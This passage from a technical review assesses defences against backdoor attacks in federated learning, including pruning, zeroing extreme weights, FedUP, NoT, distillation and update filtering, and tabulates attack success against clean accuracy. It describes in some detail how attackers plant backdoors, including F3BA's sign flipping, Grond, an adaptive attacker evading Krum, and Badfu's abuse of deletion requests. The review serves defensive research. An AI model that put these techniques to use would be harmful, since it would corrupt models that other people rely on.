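The result also depends on the trigger. In the test with five trigger shapes, pruning had removed only the backdoor with the nine-pixel trigger. Wu and colleagues then zeroed all weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, 131 to 139 in each network. Attack success fell to 0.4% for the one-pixel trigger and 1.4% for five pixels, but only to about 35% for three pixels and 33% for seven. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the fixed threshold. Clean accuracy had not fallen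 for the three- or seven-pixel triggers, so the server could have lowered $\delta$ further.

Another of their experiments supports the link between backdoors and large weights. They penalized large weights in the last convolutional layer during the original training. A strong enough penalty made it much harder for the attackers to plant the backdoor, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

More recent work outside federated learning also supports the link for common attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Many of the attacks used invisible triggers or disguised how the model represents triggered images, yet they still left a few prominent backdoor neurons. Defences that examine the model's parameters easily weakened the backdoors by exploiting this. FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method from the previous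 section, relies on the similar observation that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights.

Even so, the defence zeroes weights in only one layer. A backdoor neuron's effect on the final label also depends on the weights in the fully connected layers that follow, so an attacker could put the large weights there.

### Accuracy and attack success with and without fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues tested the whole procedure with ten clients, each holding images from three classes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one client was an attacker. On CIFAR-10, four clients were attackers and used the Distributed Backdoor Attack, in which each attacker trains with one piece of the trigger and the test images contain the whole trigger. It is unclear which network Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, because the published paper names VGG11, a standard image network, and the preprint describes a smaller one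 with four convolutional layers, but both report the same results.

The table gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success. Both versions of the defence prune the model first and zero extreme weights last. They differ only in whether the clients fine-tune the model in between.

| Dataset | No defence | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 8.4% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
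| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% / 99.7% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 13.0% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

On MNIST, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy for all 18 attacks, by as much as 8 points, and lowered the average attack success rate. Attack success rose for only four attacks, each time by less than a point. Most of the average drop came from a few attacks that still worked after pruning and zeroing. For example, success for the attack that turned a 9 into a 3 fell from 36.9% to 8.8%.

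Surprisingly, training with an attacker left a weaker backdoor, and Wu and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps a more accurate model lets the server lower $\delta$ further before accuracy reaches the limit. The honest clients' training may also have weakened the backdoor. Some attacks remained a problem either way. After fine-tuning, the model still classified a 3 with the trigger as a 9 in 26.3% of cases.

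Limiting extreme weights worked best on Fashion-MNIST. It cut the success rates of the two backdoors that had survived pruning from 93.6% and 87.7% to 0.2% and 3.2%, and average clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

Fine-tuning then recovered 3.9 of the 5.6 points of accuracy lost in the other two steps, but average attack success rose from 1.9% to 6.4%. The largest increase, from 4.6% to 17.1%, was for the attack that made the model classify ankle boots as sneakers. A server operator might reasonably accept this trade-off, since the model without fine-tuning made noticeably more mistakes on ordinary images.

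### The backdoors that returned on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was much worse. Fine-tuning raised average clean accuracy by 0.4 points and average attack success by almost 20 points. Pruning had lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, so there was little to recover. All nine attacks tried to make the model misclassify trucks, and the table shows how often each succeeded.

| Trucks classified as | No defence | After pruning | Pruning and zeroing | Pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing |
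|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88.5% | 59.9% | 21.2% | 39.6% |
| Automobile | 87.0% | 87.6% | 18.1% | 19.2% |
| Bird | 84.0% | 73.3% | 26.6% | 29.6% |
| Cat | 87.7% | 12.0% | 13.1% | 45.8% |
| Deer | 85.3% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 49.1% |
| Dog | 85.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Frog | 91.3% | 82.6% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Horse | 91.2% | 85.7% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Ship | 88.2% | 10.8% | 12.8% | 49.9% |

The attack that made the model classify trucks as deer succeeded 4.1% of the time without fine-tuning and 49.1% with it, while fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by one point. For the attack that made the model classify trucks as dogs, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 4.8% to 46.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

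The four backdoors that came back most strongly (cat, deer, dog and ship) are those that pruning had reduced to 12% or less. Zeroing extreme weights right after pruning did not reduce them further, which suggests that they had relied on dormant neurons rather than extreme weights. The attackers probably rebuilt them in the remaining neurons during the recovery rounds, again without weights extreme enough for the last step to catch.

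The frog and horse backdoors, by contrast, survived pruning, but zeroing extreme weights removed most of their effect, with or without fine-tuning. With only one run per target, part of this pattern may be chance. Still, it is a serious problem for the defence, because the recovery rounds did the most damage where pruning had worked best.

Wu and colleagues state in the published abstract that attack success on CIFAR-10 falls by more than 70% for a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. That describes the version without fine-tuning, which lowered attack success by 74.6 points, but with fine-tuning the drop was 54.9 points. They also claim in the introduction that average attack success is below 2% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it is that low only on Fashion-MNIST without fine-tuning.

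The tables also omit attack success after fine-tuning but before the server zeroes any weights, which would test the main argument most directly. Wu and colleagues write that fine-tuning pushes attack success back to a high level, but they do not report how high, so we can't tell how much zeroing the weights reduces it. For the deer backdoor, attack success was 49.1% after the server zeroed the weights. It might have been 90% before that step, or it might have been 50%, in which case the step did almost nothing.

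The complete defence still compares fairly well with Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and uses it to remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues let Neural Cleanse use the test images as clean data and reported the lowest attack success it reached across several learning rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing |
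|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0% / 3.8% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% / 94.7% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% / 47.9% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

Neural Cleanse failed almost completely on Fashion-MNIST, even with better data than a federated server would normally have. On CIFAR-10, both methods left a backdoor that an attacker could use.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the defence. Wu and colleagues discuss several ways attackers could adapt, but they give data for only one of their replies to these possible attacks.

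An attacker could send false rankings or votes to protect the backdoor neurons. Wu and colleagues say this has almost no effect when attackers make up 10% of the clients, because the honest clients outnumber them. They say they tested this but don't include the results.

A pruning-aware attacker would train the backdoor into neurons that the server is going to keep. Wu and colleagues gave such an attacker the final list of pruned neurons and again report, without figures, that the defence still worked. They consider it nearly impossible for a real attacker to get this list. That may be true before pruning, but in the recovery rounds the server sends the pruned model to every client. The attackers can then see which neurons are missing and train the backdoor into the remaining ones.

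Attackers could also keep their own weights small so that the last step has no extreme weights to remove. Wu and colleagues argue that this forces the backdoor to use dormant neurons, which pruning then removes, but they report no results for this case either. Their argument also covers only the original training, because the server prunes before the recovery rounds and not after them. An attacker who keeps its weights small during those rounds has to evade only the last step.

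Xu, Liu and colleagues built Grond, an attack based on a similar principle. While training the backdoored model, the attacker repeatedly finds and prunes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in the input, which forces the backdoor to spread across the whole network. Grond withstood four pruning defences and five fine-tuning defences better than any of the 12 earlier attacks they tested, and adding the same pruning step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove. This undermines the claim that a backdoor without prominent weights must be easy to prune. But Grond's attacker controls the entire training process, whereas a malicious client controls only its own updates. Xu, Liu and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives averaging with honest clients.

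Wu and colleagues varied the number of attackers on MNIST, with ten clients in total. Pruning alone stopped working, but the complete defence still removed most of the backdoor's effect even when more than half the clients were attackers. They credit the last step, which uses no information from clients. In another MNIST test, with five attackers among 50 clients, the defence worked about equally well whether the server picked 5 or 25 clients per training round.

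Both tests used the easiest of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, average attack success remained at 32.7% with four attackers among ten clients, the only number of attackers Wu and colleagues tested on that dataset.

### Tests by other researchers

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested the pruning and zeroing steps independently. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and chose the participants at random in each round, so the attackers were not always present. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny-ImageNet, both made up of small photographs. They tested the Distributed Backdoor Attack, Neurotoxin, which is designed to make backdoors last longer, and their own attack, F3BA.

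F3BA flips the signs of a small fraction of weights instead of enlarging the attacker's update. The attacker compares each weight with its latest change in the global model to find weights that matter little to the ordinary task. It selects about 1% of the weights in the convolutional layers and 0.1% in the fully connected ones, and flips their signs where that makes the network respond more strongly to the trigger. It then trains the model to connect this response with the false label, and also optimises the trigger itself.

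Flipping a sign does not change the size of a weight. A weight of 0.1 becomes −0.1, and in a layer whose mean is close to zero, both are equally far from the limit. Later training can still enlarge some weights, but flipping signs does not by itself create extreme weights for the zeroing step to remove.

On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded despite the defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, F3BA still succeeded, while the other two attacks weakened as training went on. Fang and Chen attribute this weakening to the honest clients' updates overpowering the malicious ones, so the defence may have contributed little to it. Clean accuracy also dropped suddenly in some rounds, because some of the large weights the server set to zero were important for classifying ordinary images.

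The defence lowered clean accuracy even when there was no attack. In the longer version of *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with the defence and 71.7% with plain federated averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 32.1% and 37.8%. Wu and colleagues reported a much smaller drop on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point.

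Fang and Chen tested a different procedure, so these results do not refute the full one. Their server pruned the model and zeroed extreme weights during training, repeating the zeroing every few rounds, whereas Wu and colleagues do both after training and zero the weights as the last step. Attackers in the test could therefore use later rounds to restore a backdoor that these steps had weakened.

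It is also unclear which neurons Fang and Chen pruned. They call the defence FedMV Pruning, but they describe rankings, not votes. In the longer version, the least active neuron gets the lowest rank, and the server removes the neurons with the higher average ranks. Taken literally, this would delete the most active neurons, which is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues intended and would explain some of the lost accuracy. The description may just contain a wording error.

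Ding and colleagues tested pruning without fine-tuning or zeroing extreme weights. They used the Distributed Backdoor Attack with four attackers among ten clients and non-IID data, much like the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wu and colleagues. The server used its own clean images to identify and prune low-activation neurons in a fully connected layer. On MNIST, this cut attack success to 0.2% or less for all three target labels. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed between 79% and 92%, and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points.

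Wu and colleagues had reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 by pruning alone. If the higher figures are more typical of harder datasets, the last step has to remove most of the backdoor by itself, after the attackers have had about ten more rounds of training.

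## Excluding suspected attackers before the recovery rounds

On CIFAR-10, the backdoors came back while attackers were taking part in the recovery rounds, so an obvious remedy is to remove the attackers first. In FedUP, a method by Romandini and colleagues, the server identifies the malicious clients, zeroes the weights that differ most between them and the honest clients, and runs the recovery rounds with only the remaining clients. The pruning needs a correct list of attackers, but no clean data at the server or activation reports from clients.

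### Why excluding the attackers is not enough

Excluding attackers stops new poisoned updates but leaves the existing backdoor in place, and further training on clean images may not remove it. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with ten clients, one of them an attacker. When the nine honest clients continued training alone, attack success fell only from 96.2% to 94.3% on a CIFAR-10 network, and from 98.9% to 77.2% on MNIST. Romandini and colleagues also found that ten rounds without the attackers weakened a backdoor but did not remove it.

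Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues (2025), in *NoT*, give a mathematical reason. Let $L_r$ be the model's error on the remaining clients' data and $L_u$ its error on the data it should forget. Forgetting means widening the gap $\delta = |L_r - L_u|$. If training follows the gradient of $L_r$ smoothly, the parameters move at speed $\|\nabla L_r\|$ while the error falls at rate $\|\nabla L_r\|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance they cover in time $t$ is at most the square root of $t$ times the total fall in error. If the gap changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then

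$$t \;\ge\; \frac{(\delta_t-\delta_0)^2}{K^2\,\big(L_r(0)-L_r(t)\big)}$$

The full theorem has an extra term for the randomness of training. A model that has finished training has almost no error left to reduce, so the denominator is tiny and forgetting is slow. Damaging the model beforehand raises $L_r(0)$. If the possible fall in error grows from 0.01 to 1, the minimum time falls to a hundredth of what it was. Because this is only a lower limit, damage makes fast forgetting possible but does not ensure that the model forgets the backdoor.

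### How FedUP chooses which weights to remove

FedUP damages the model selectively, using the models that clients sent in the last round before the removal:

1. The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies the result by the size of that weight in the previous global model.
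3. In each convolutional and fully connected layer, it sets the highest-scoring share of weights to zero. It does this in the honest clients' average and discards the malicious one.
4. The remaining clients train the pruned model for a few recovery rounds.

If weight $j$ is $g_j$ in the global model, $b_j$ in the honest average and $m_j$ in the malicious average, its score is

$$s_j = (m_j-b_j)^2\,|g_j|$$

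For example, take a layer with four weights, from which the server removes one.

| Weight | Global $g$ | Honest $b$ | Malicious $m$ | $(m-b)^2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| D | −0.90 | −0.88 | −1.28 | 0.16 | 0.144 |

The two groups disagree equally about C and D, but D has much more influence on the layer's output, so the server zeroes D. Recovery starts from 0.50, 0.78, 0.03 and 0. The remaining clients can then train D away from zero to whatever value suits their data.

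The published pseudocode multiplies by $g_j$ rather than its magnitude. D's score would then be −0.144, the lowest of the four, and the server would remove B. This may be a notation error, since the accompanying text refers to high-magnitude weights. But an implementation that followed the pseudocode would keep large negative weights, however strongly the attackers had changed them.

Romandini and colleagues remove more weights when the honest clients' data is similar, because malicious updates then stand out more and the clients can quickly relearn anything useful that was lost. They suggest the share

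$$P = 0.01 + 0.14\,z^5$$

where $z$ is the similarity of the clients' last layers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their experiments, $z$ was about 0.98 for IID data (data with the same distribution at every client) and 0.78 for non-IID data. They give the resulting shares as roughly 10% and 5%, although the formula yields nearly 14% for the IID case.

### Why it removes important weights

Fine-pruning targets dormant neurons because the defender doesn't know which parts of the network the attacker changed. A FedUP server can compare the attackers' models with the honest ones, so it can also remove weights that matter to ordinary images and rely on the honest clients to restore the lost accuracy. Sharing neurons with clean inputs therefore doesn't protect a backdoor from FedUP, as it does from ordinary pruning.

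The scoring can also miss a backdoor spread over many small weights, because those weights would score low, as C does in the example. Another limitation is that FedUP uses models from only one round. If the attackers planted the backdoor earlier and then behaved honestly, their last models could not be used to identify the weights that carry it. Romandini and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that detection happens in a round when the attackers are active.

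Removing the weights that were largest in the malicious models eliminated the backdoor, while removing the same share of weights at random left part of it. After the targeted removal, the model typically took 8 to 10 rounds to recover, and sometimes did not return to its original accuracy.

### Results when the server knows the attackers

The main backdoor experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which 30% to 45% were malicious. Each attacker put a small white square on 10% of its images so that the model would learn to misclassify them. Accuracy on malicious data measures how often the model still gives the answers the attackers taught it.

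| Clients (attackers) | Data | Weights pruned | Accuracy on malicious data | Test accuracy | Rounds to recover / retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | IID | 10% | 88% → 2% | 75% → 75% | 2 / 33 |
| 5 (2) | non-IID | 5% | 93% → 5% | 75% → 73% | 2 / 40 |
| 10 (4) | IID | 10% | 89% → 2% | 75% → 73% | 1 / 26 |
| 10 (4) | non-IID | 5% | 90% → 3% | 74% → 73% | 1 / 23 |
| 20 (9) | IID | 12% | 93% → 3% | 75% → 74% | 3 / 37 |
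| 20 (9) | non-IID | 3% | 90% → 3% | 73% → 71% | 2 / 47 |

Across all ten settings, accuracy on malicious data fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, within a point of a model retrained from scratch without the attackers. Test accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Recovery took 1 to 3 rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining, and stayed within a limit that Romandini and colleagues derive from the share of pruned weights.

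These results are far better than those from the recovery rounds with all clients, where average attack success on CIFAR-10 ended at 32.7%. But the server in these experiments had the advantage of knowing exactly which clients were malicious, and the table shows the pruning share that worked best in each setting. A real server can't measure accuracy on malicious data, so it would have to choose the share with the formula. Romandini and colleagues write that slightly different shares make little difference but require some extra rounds.

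### Flipping the first layer instead

In NoT, a simpler method by Khalil and colleagues, the server multiplies the first layer's weights by −1, and the remaining clients then fine-tune the model. A neuron whose weighted inputs added up to 0.7 now gets −0.7 and becomes inactive, while a previously inactive one may become active. The later layers receive signals they were not trained for, so the error jumps and the clients' training has to readjust those layers. The server needs no stored updates and does not have to identify which weights the attackers changed, but it still needs to know which clients to exclude.

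When Romandini and colleagues reimplemented NoT and ran it on their backdoor task, it took 5 to 15 rounds to recover on IID data and 12 to 20 on non-IID data, compared with 1 to 3 for FedUP. On non-IID data, NoT's final test accuracy was also up to 2 points lower than FedUP's. This makes sense because NoT disrupts the whole first layer, including everything it learned from honest clients. In Khalil and colleagues' own backdoor test, with one poisoned client in ten, NoT closely matched a retrained model and used about 81% as much communication as retraining.

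Researchers agree less on whether NoT removes the backdoor. Romandini and colleagues state that it does but leave the figures out of their comparison. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, also tested NoT with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 38.6% of attacks still succeeded. They divided the data among clients much more unevenly, which may explain the difference.

Li and colleagues also found that, after their own removal step, ordinary federated averaging with the remaining clients ended with an attack success rate of 45.8%. They attribute this to the model drifting back towards its earlier state. The rate ended at 0% when the clients kept the feature-extracting layers fixed and the server blocked changes that moved the final layer back towards its old weights. Their removal step needs the excluded client's cooperation, so a server could not use it against a real attacker, but the result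 still suggests that training with only honest clients doesn't guarantee a safe recovery.

### What happens when detection is wrong

A detector can mistakenly exclude an honest client or miss an attacker. Romandini and colleagues tested only the first mistake, which is less dangerous. Test accuracy fell by at most 2 points and recovered within 2 to 5 rounds. Accuracy on the excluded client's own data fell from 87–99% to 80–86%, which was still above the model's test accuracy. The model tolerated the loss of one client because the others held similar data. If a hospital were the only client treating a rare disease, its data would be harder to replace.

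Romandini and colleagues do not test a case where the detector misses an attacker, who then stays for the recovery rounds. In their test that removes an honest client, the notation changes from ten clients with four attackers to nine clients with four attackers, which suggests that the attackers remained in training. If so, this experiment was close to the missing test, but they do not report whether the backdoor survived.

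Attackers that the detector misses can endanger the recovery even when the server prunes the right weights. Suppose that six of 20 clients are malicious, that the detector misses two of them, and that every attacker's value for some weight exceeds the honest value by $d$. The average over the 16 clients judged honest is then too high by $2d/16$, or $d/8$. The difference between this average and that of the detected attackers shrinks from $d$ to $7d/8$, and its square to about 77% of what it was. If this happens to every weight, the ranking stays the same and the server still removes the right ones. But the model from which recovery starts contains an eighth of the malicious change, and the two remaining attackers can train the zeroed weights back. Either of them could also enlarge its update about 16 times to offset the averaging, which might restore those weights in a single round.

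The most relevant test is of an older method, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which starts again from a fresh model and replays the training without the detected attackers. To spare the clients most of the work, the server estimates their updates from a stored record of every round and requests real updates only occasionally. In the test, attackers that the detector had missed sent malicious updates whenever the server requested real ones. Against attacks meant to ruin overall accuracy, FedRecover generally matched full retraining, but it did worse under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

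Cao and colleagues tested backdoor attacks in which the missed attackers enlarged their updates to make up for those who had been caught. Attack success on MNIST stayed low, but the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It discarded 20 values at each end, as many as there were attackers in the default setting, so it could have removed all the attackers' extreme values even if the detector had caught none of them. FedUP uses plain averaging and starts from the poisoned model, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform if some attackers were missed.

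One response is to distrust the remaining clients as well. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes UnlearnGuard, which estimates what each client should send during the removal and filters out updates that deviate from those estimates.

### How accurate detection is on uneven data

Non-IID data makes detection harder because honest updates also differ from one another. For example, a client that has mostly pictures of trucks will make large changes to the truck-related weights, and so will an attacker who wants trucks classified as deer. A detector strict enough to exclude the attackers then also excludes many honest clients.

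*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with seven earlier defences, using data distributed unevenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows the results for an ordinary backdoor attack on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% |
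| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| SPMC | 1.0% | 7.2% |

Of 16 honest clients, FLAME flagged about five and Snowball flagged 14. FedSurrogate flagged one or two, because it concentrates on the layers where clients disagree most and keeps a score for each client over many rounds. A server that excluded clients permanently would also need to avoid acting on a single flag. If a 9.1% error rate applied independently in each round, about 60% of honest clients would be flagged at least once within ten rounds.

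Much of the difficulty comes from uneven data across clients. When Abacha and colleagues gave all clients similar data, the average attack success rate against AlignIns was 0.3%, compared with 60.7% on non-IID data. Against FoolsGold, the rates were 0.5% and 25.9%.

Detection also depends on the type of attack. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10, FedGrad caught 1% of the attackers and flagged 98% of the honest clients. A FedUP server that used these results would discard almost all the honest models and leave almost all the attackers to fine-tune the pruned model.

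The attack success rate against FedSurrogate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% attackers, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. Abacha and colleagues attribute the failures to attackers that FedSurrogate did not detect. FedUP's hardest experiment used the same dataset and network and also had 45% attackers (nine out of 20 clients), but the server already knew who they were. Romandini and colleagues state a theorem that FedUP removes the attackers' influence whenever they are a minority. The proof relies on the assumption that the server can detect attackers whenever honest clients outnumber them, which the FedSurrogate experiments contradict.

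Newer detectors may do better if the server has a little clean data. The detector in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs only ten clean images. The server repeatedly trains each client's model to do worse on those images and looks for models that respond unusually. The detector's reported robustness across six backdoor attacks approaches that of methods with much larger clean sets.

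### Subtracting the attackers' updates

Wu and colleagues propose in their 2024 paper to repair the model without any clients. It still requires the server to identify the attackers, but a missed attacker has no recovery rounds to exploit. The server first subtracts everything that attacker $i$ contributed over $K$ rounds:

$$M' = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_{t,i}$$

Here $M_K$ is the final global model, $N$ is the number of clients and $\Delta M_{t,i}$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. Subtracting the attacker's updates does not give the model that honest training would have produced, and often leaves a badly damaged one. After the first round, the honest clients computed their updates from a model that already contained the attacker's changes, and subtraction cannot undo the effect of those changes on the honest updates.

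The server repairs it by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The old backdoored model is the teacher and the damaged model is the student. For each input $x$ in a set of unlabelled data, the student adjusts its class probabilities to match the teacher's by reducing

$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(M_K(x)/T)\,\|\,\sigma(M'(x)/T)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a model's scores into probabilities, KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and a higher $T$ evens the probabilities out, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible. Using a backdoored teacher sounds reckless, but without the trigger it behaves like a normal model. The student never sees the trigger, so it has no examples from which to learn the backdoor.

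The tests had ten clients with similar data and one attacker. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success.

| Task | Backdoored | Retrained | After subtraction | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% / 98.9% | 98.7% / 0.3% | 93.6% / 0.1% | 98.7% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1% / 96.2% | 84.3% / 3.8% | 32.9% / 0% | 84.8% / 2.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.7% / 96.0% | 99.6% / 0% | 11.2% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% |
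| Film reviews | 92.4% / 100% | 92.4% / 8.9% | 91.6% / 5.6% | 92.9% / 7.5% |

The attack success rates of zero after subtraction are weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a network that misclassifies most ordinary images will also fail to assign the attacker's label to triggered ones. The results after distillation are much stronger evidence, since distillation restored accuracy without restoring the backdoor. Distilling into a randomly initialised network instead reached only 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the model left after subtraction had kept something useful.

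Wu and colleagues also report that the new method lowers attack success on CIFAR-10 by 94.0 points, compared with 54.9 for their earlier pruning defence. The 54.9-point figure matches the result in the earlier paper, where four of ten clients were attackers and the data was non-IID. The comparison therefore greatly favours the new method.

Attackers that the server fails to exclude can still leave a working backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested the Distributed Backdoor Attack on MNIST with four attackers. After the server removed one attacker's updates and distilled the model, that attacker's piece of the trigger no longer worked, but the complete trigger still did. The server had to remove the updates of at least two attackers to disable the complete trigger.

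The method also needs data and storage that not every server has:

- The unlabelled data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and there was as much of it as one client held. With ten clients, that is a tenth of their combined data, well above the 1% to 4% that Fenaux and colleagues allow, although those examples need labels. A few poisoned examples did no harm on MNIST, where the method still worked reliably as long as they made up less than 10% of the set.
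- The server does not know in advance who will turn out to be an attacker, so it must keep a running total of updates for every client. Each total is as large as the model. For a network with 11 million parameters, at four bytes each, that comes to 44 megabytes per client, or 440 gigabytes for 10,000 clients.

The server must also see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. FedUP has the same problem, although it needs the clients' models from only one round.

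In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the storage by keeping only the attackers' last ten updates or so. The server averages these updates, uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby direction that does even more harm, and moves the model in the opposite direction while the honest clients train. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 88.2% to 1.3% and clean accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.4%. But Zhao and colleagues also assume that the server has found every attacker.

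### When the removal procedure is the target

The ability to remove a client's influence also creates a new vulnerability. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Badfu* with data-deletion requests, which privacy law may oblige a server to honour. A malicious client trains on poisoned examples and others that mask their effect, so the model behaves normally during training. The client then asks the server to remove the influence of the masking examples, and the backdoor becomes active when the server complies.

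This attack does not carry over directly to FedUP, because the server starts the removal and clients cannot request it. But malicious clients could get themselves detected repeatedly, forcing the server to keep pruning and repairing the model. Romandini and colleagues therefore set a minimum gap between removals, for example ten rounds, and have the server handle all attackers detected during that gap together. They report no experiment with this limit. Under it, a backdoor discovered just after one removal may have to stay in the model until the next.

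## Filtering updates during training and cleaning the model afterwards

Unlike FedUP, the defence that Fenaux and colleagues propose does not need a correct list of attackers. The server filters or limits unusual updates in every training round, then fine-tunes the finished model on its own clean data. They argue that pruning and fine-tuning, which both try to remove a backdoor already in the model, work only if the attacker planted it weakly, so the server should combine one of them with a defence that keeps strong backdoors out.

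### Large and small deviations

The argument depends on how far malicious updates lie from honest ones in a training round. Fenaux and colleagues measure this as

$$D = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|_2$$

where $\bar u_{\text{honest}}$ and $\bar u_{\text{malicious}}$ are the average updates of the two groups, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness of training, and the bars stand for ordinary distance, taken over all the model's weights.

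If $D$ is large, the malicious updates stand out from the honest majority, and the server can discard them or limit their effect. If $D$ is small, they are hard to detect, but the model should also differ little from a clean one, so a short period of clean training should remove the backdoor. Suppose a filter stops every attack with $D$ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor planted with $D$ below 3. An attacker can then succeed only with $D$ from 3 to 5. If fine-tuning worked for $D$ up to 5, no attack would succeed.

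Fenaux and colleagues argue that the two limits exist but never measure them or show that they meet, so their claim that the combination must succeed against any attack, given the right parameters, is too strong. $D$ also describes only a single round. A hundred rounds that each push the model by 0.1 in the same direction can move it by 10, and fine-tuning has to undo the total.

### Why the filters fail alone

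Fenaux and colleagues tested three ways of limiting outliers on CIFAR-10, with the images split evenly and at random among 20 clients. They let the attackers see all the honest updates in each round, as well as the defence and its settings, which is more than attackers usually know.

Krum, the strictest of the three, adds only one client's update to the model in each round. With $n$ clients and $m$ assumed attackers, it scores each update $u_i$ by its total distance to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours,

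$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|u_i - u_j\|_2$$

and picks the update with the lowest score. A single attacker defeated Krum by moving its update close enough to the honest ones, and Krum then chose that update in every round. Clean accuracy even improved, because the malicious update now included the average work of all the honest clients, whereas Krum normally passes on the work of one.

Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a set limit. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded at every limit tested. Stricter limits only delayed it, and they lowered clean accuracy by up to 20%.

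Median of means divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. It withstood one attacker but not two. With two, each weight moved only slightly per round, but the small shifts eventually planted the backdoor.

### Clipped super-fine-tuning

For the cleaning stage, Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which Sha and colleagues developed for centrally trained models. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. High rates move the model away from the attacker's weights, and lower rates let it recover accuracy. In the original settings, the base rate is 0.0003 and the peaks are 0.1 and 0.001.

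These settings suited a model trained at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 1,000 passes over the data. They did not work for federated models, whose learning rates and training lengths differ. Without a limit on the steps, super-fine-tuning destroyed the model's accuracy and did not remove the backdoor.

The remedy was gradient clipping. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a limit $c$, the server shortens it to $c$ without changing its direction:

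$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 60 would move the weights by 6 under plain gradient descent, but by only 0.5 with $c = 5$. So the server can keep the high learning rates without letting a few steep gradients ruin the model.

### Results of the combinations

In the main experiment, the server made 100 passes over 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success for a BadNets-style trigger, both measured after fine-tuning and averaged over three runs.

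| Defence during training | 1 attacker in 20 | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% / 87.5% | 79.4% / 93.7% | 80.3% / 91.5% | 82.2% / 98.7% |
| Krum | 76.2% / 11.7% | 75.1% / 10.9% | 74.9% / 19.1% | 76.0% / 36.3% |
| Norm bounding | 84.2% / 17.3% | 84.0% / 40.3% | 83.5% / 67.9% | 84.0% / 84.0% |
| Median of means | 78.7% / 4.8% | 79.1% / 84.7% | 79.6% / 96.7% | 81.8% / 90.8% |

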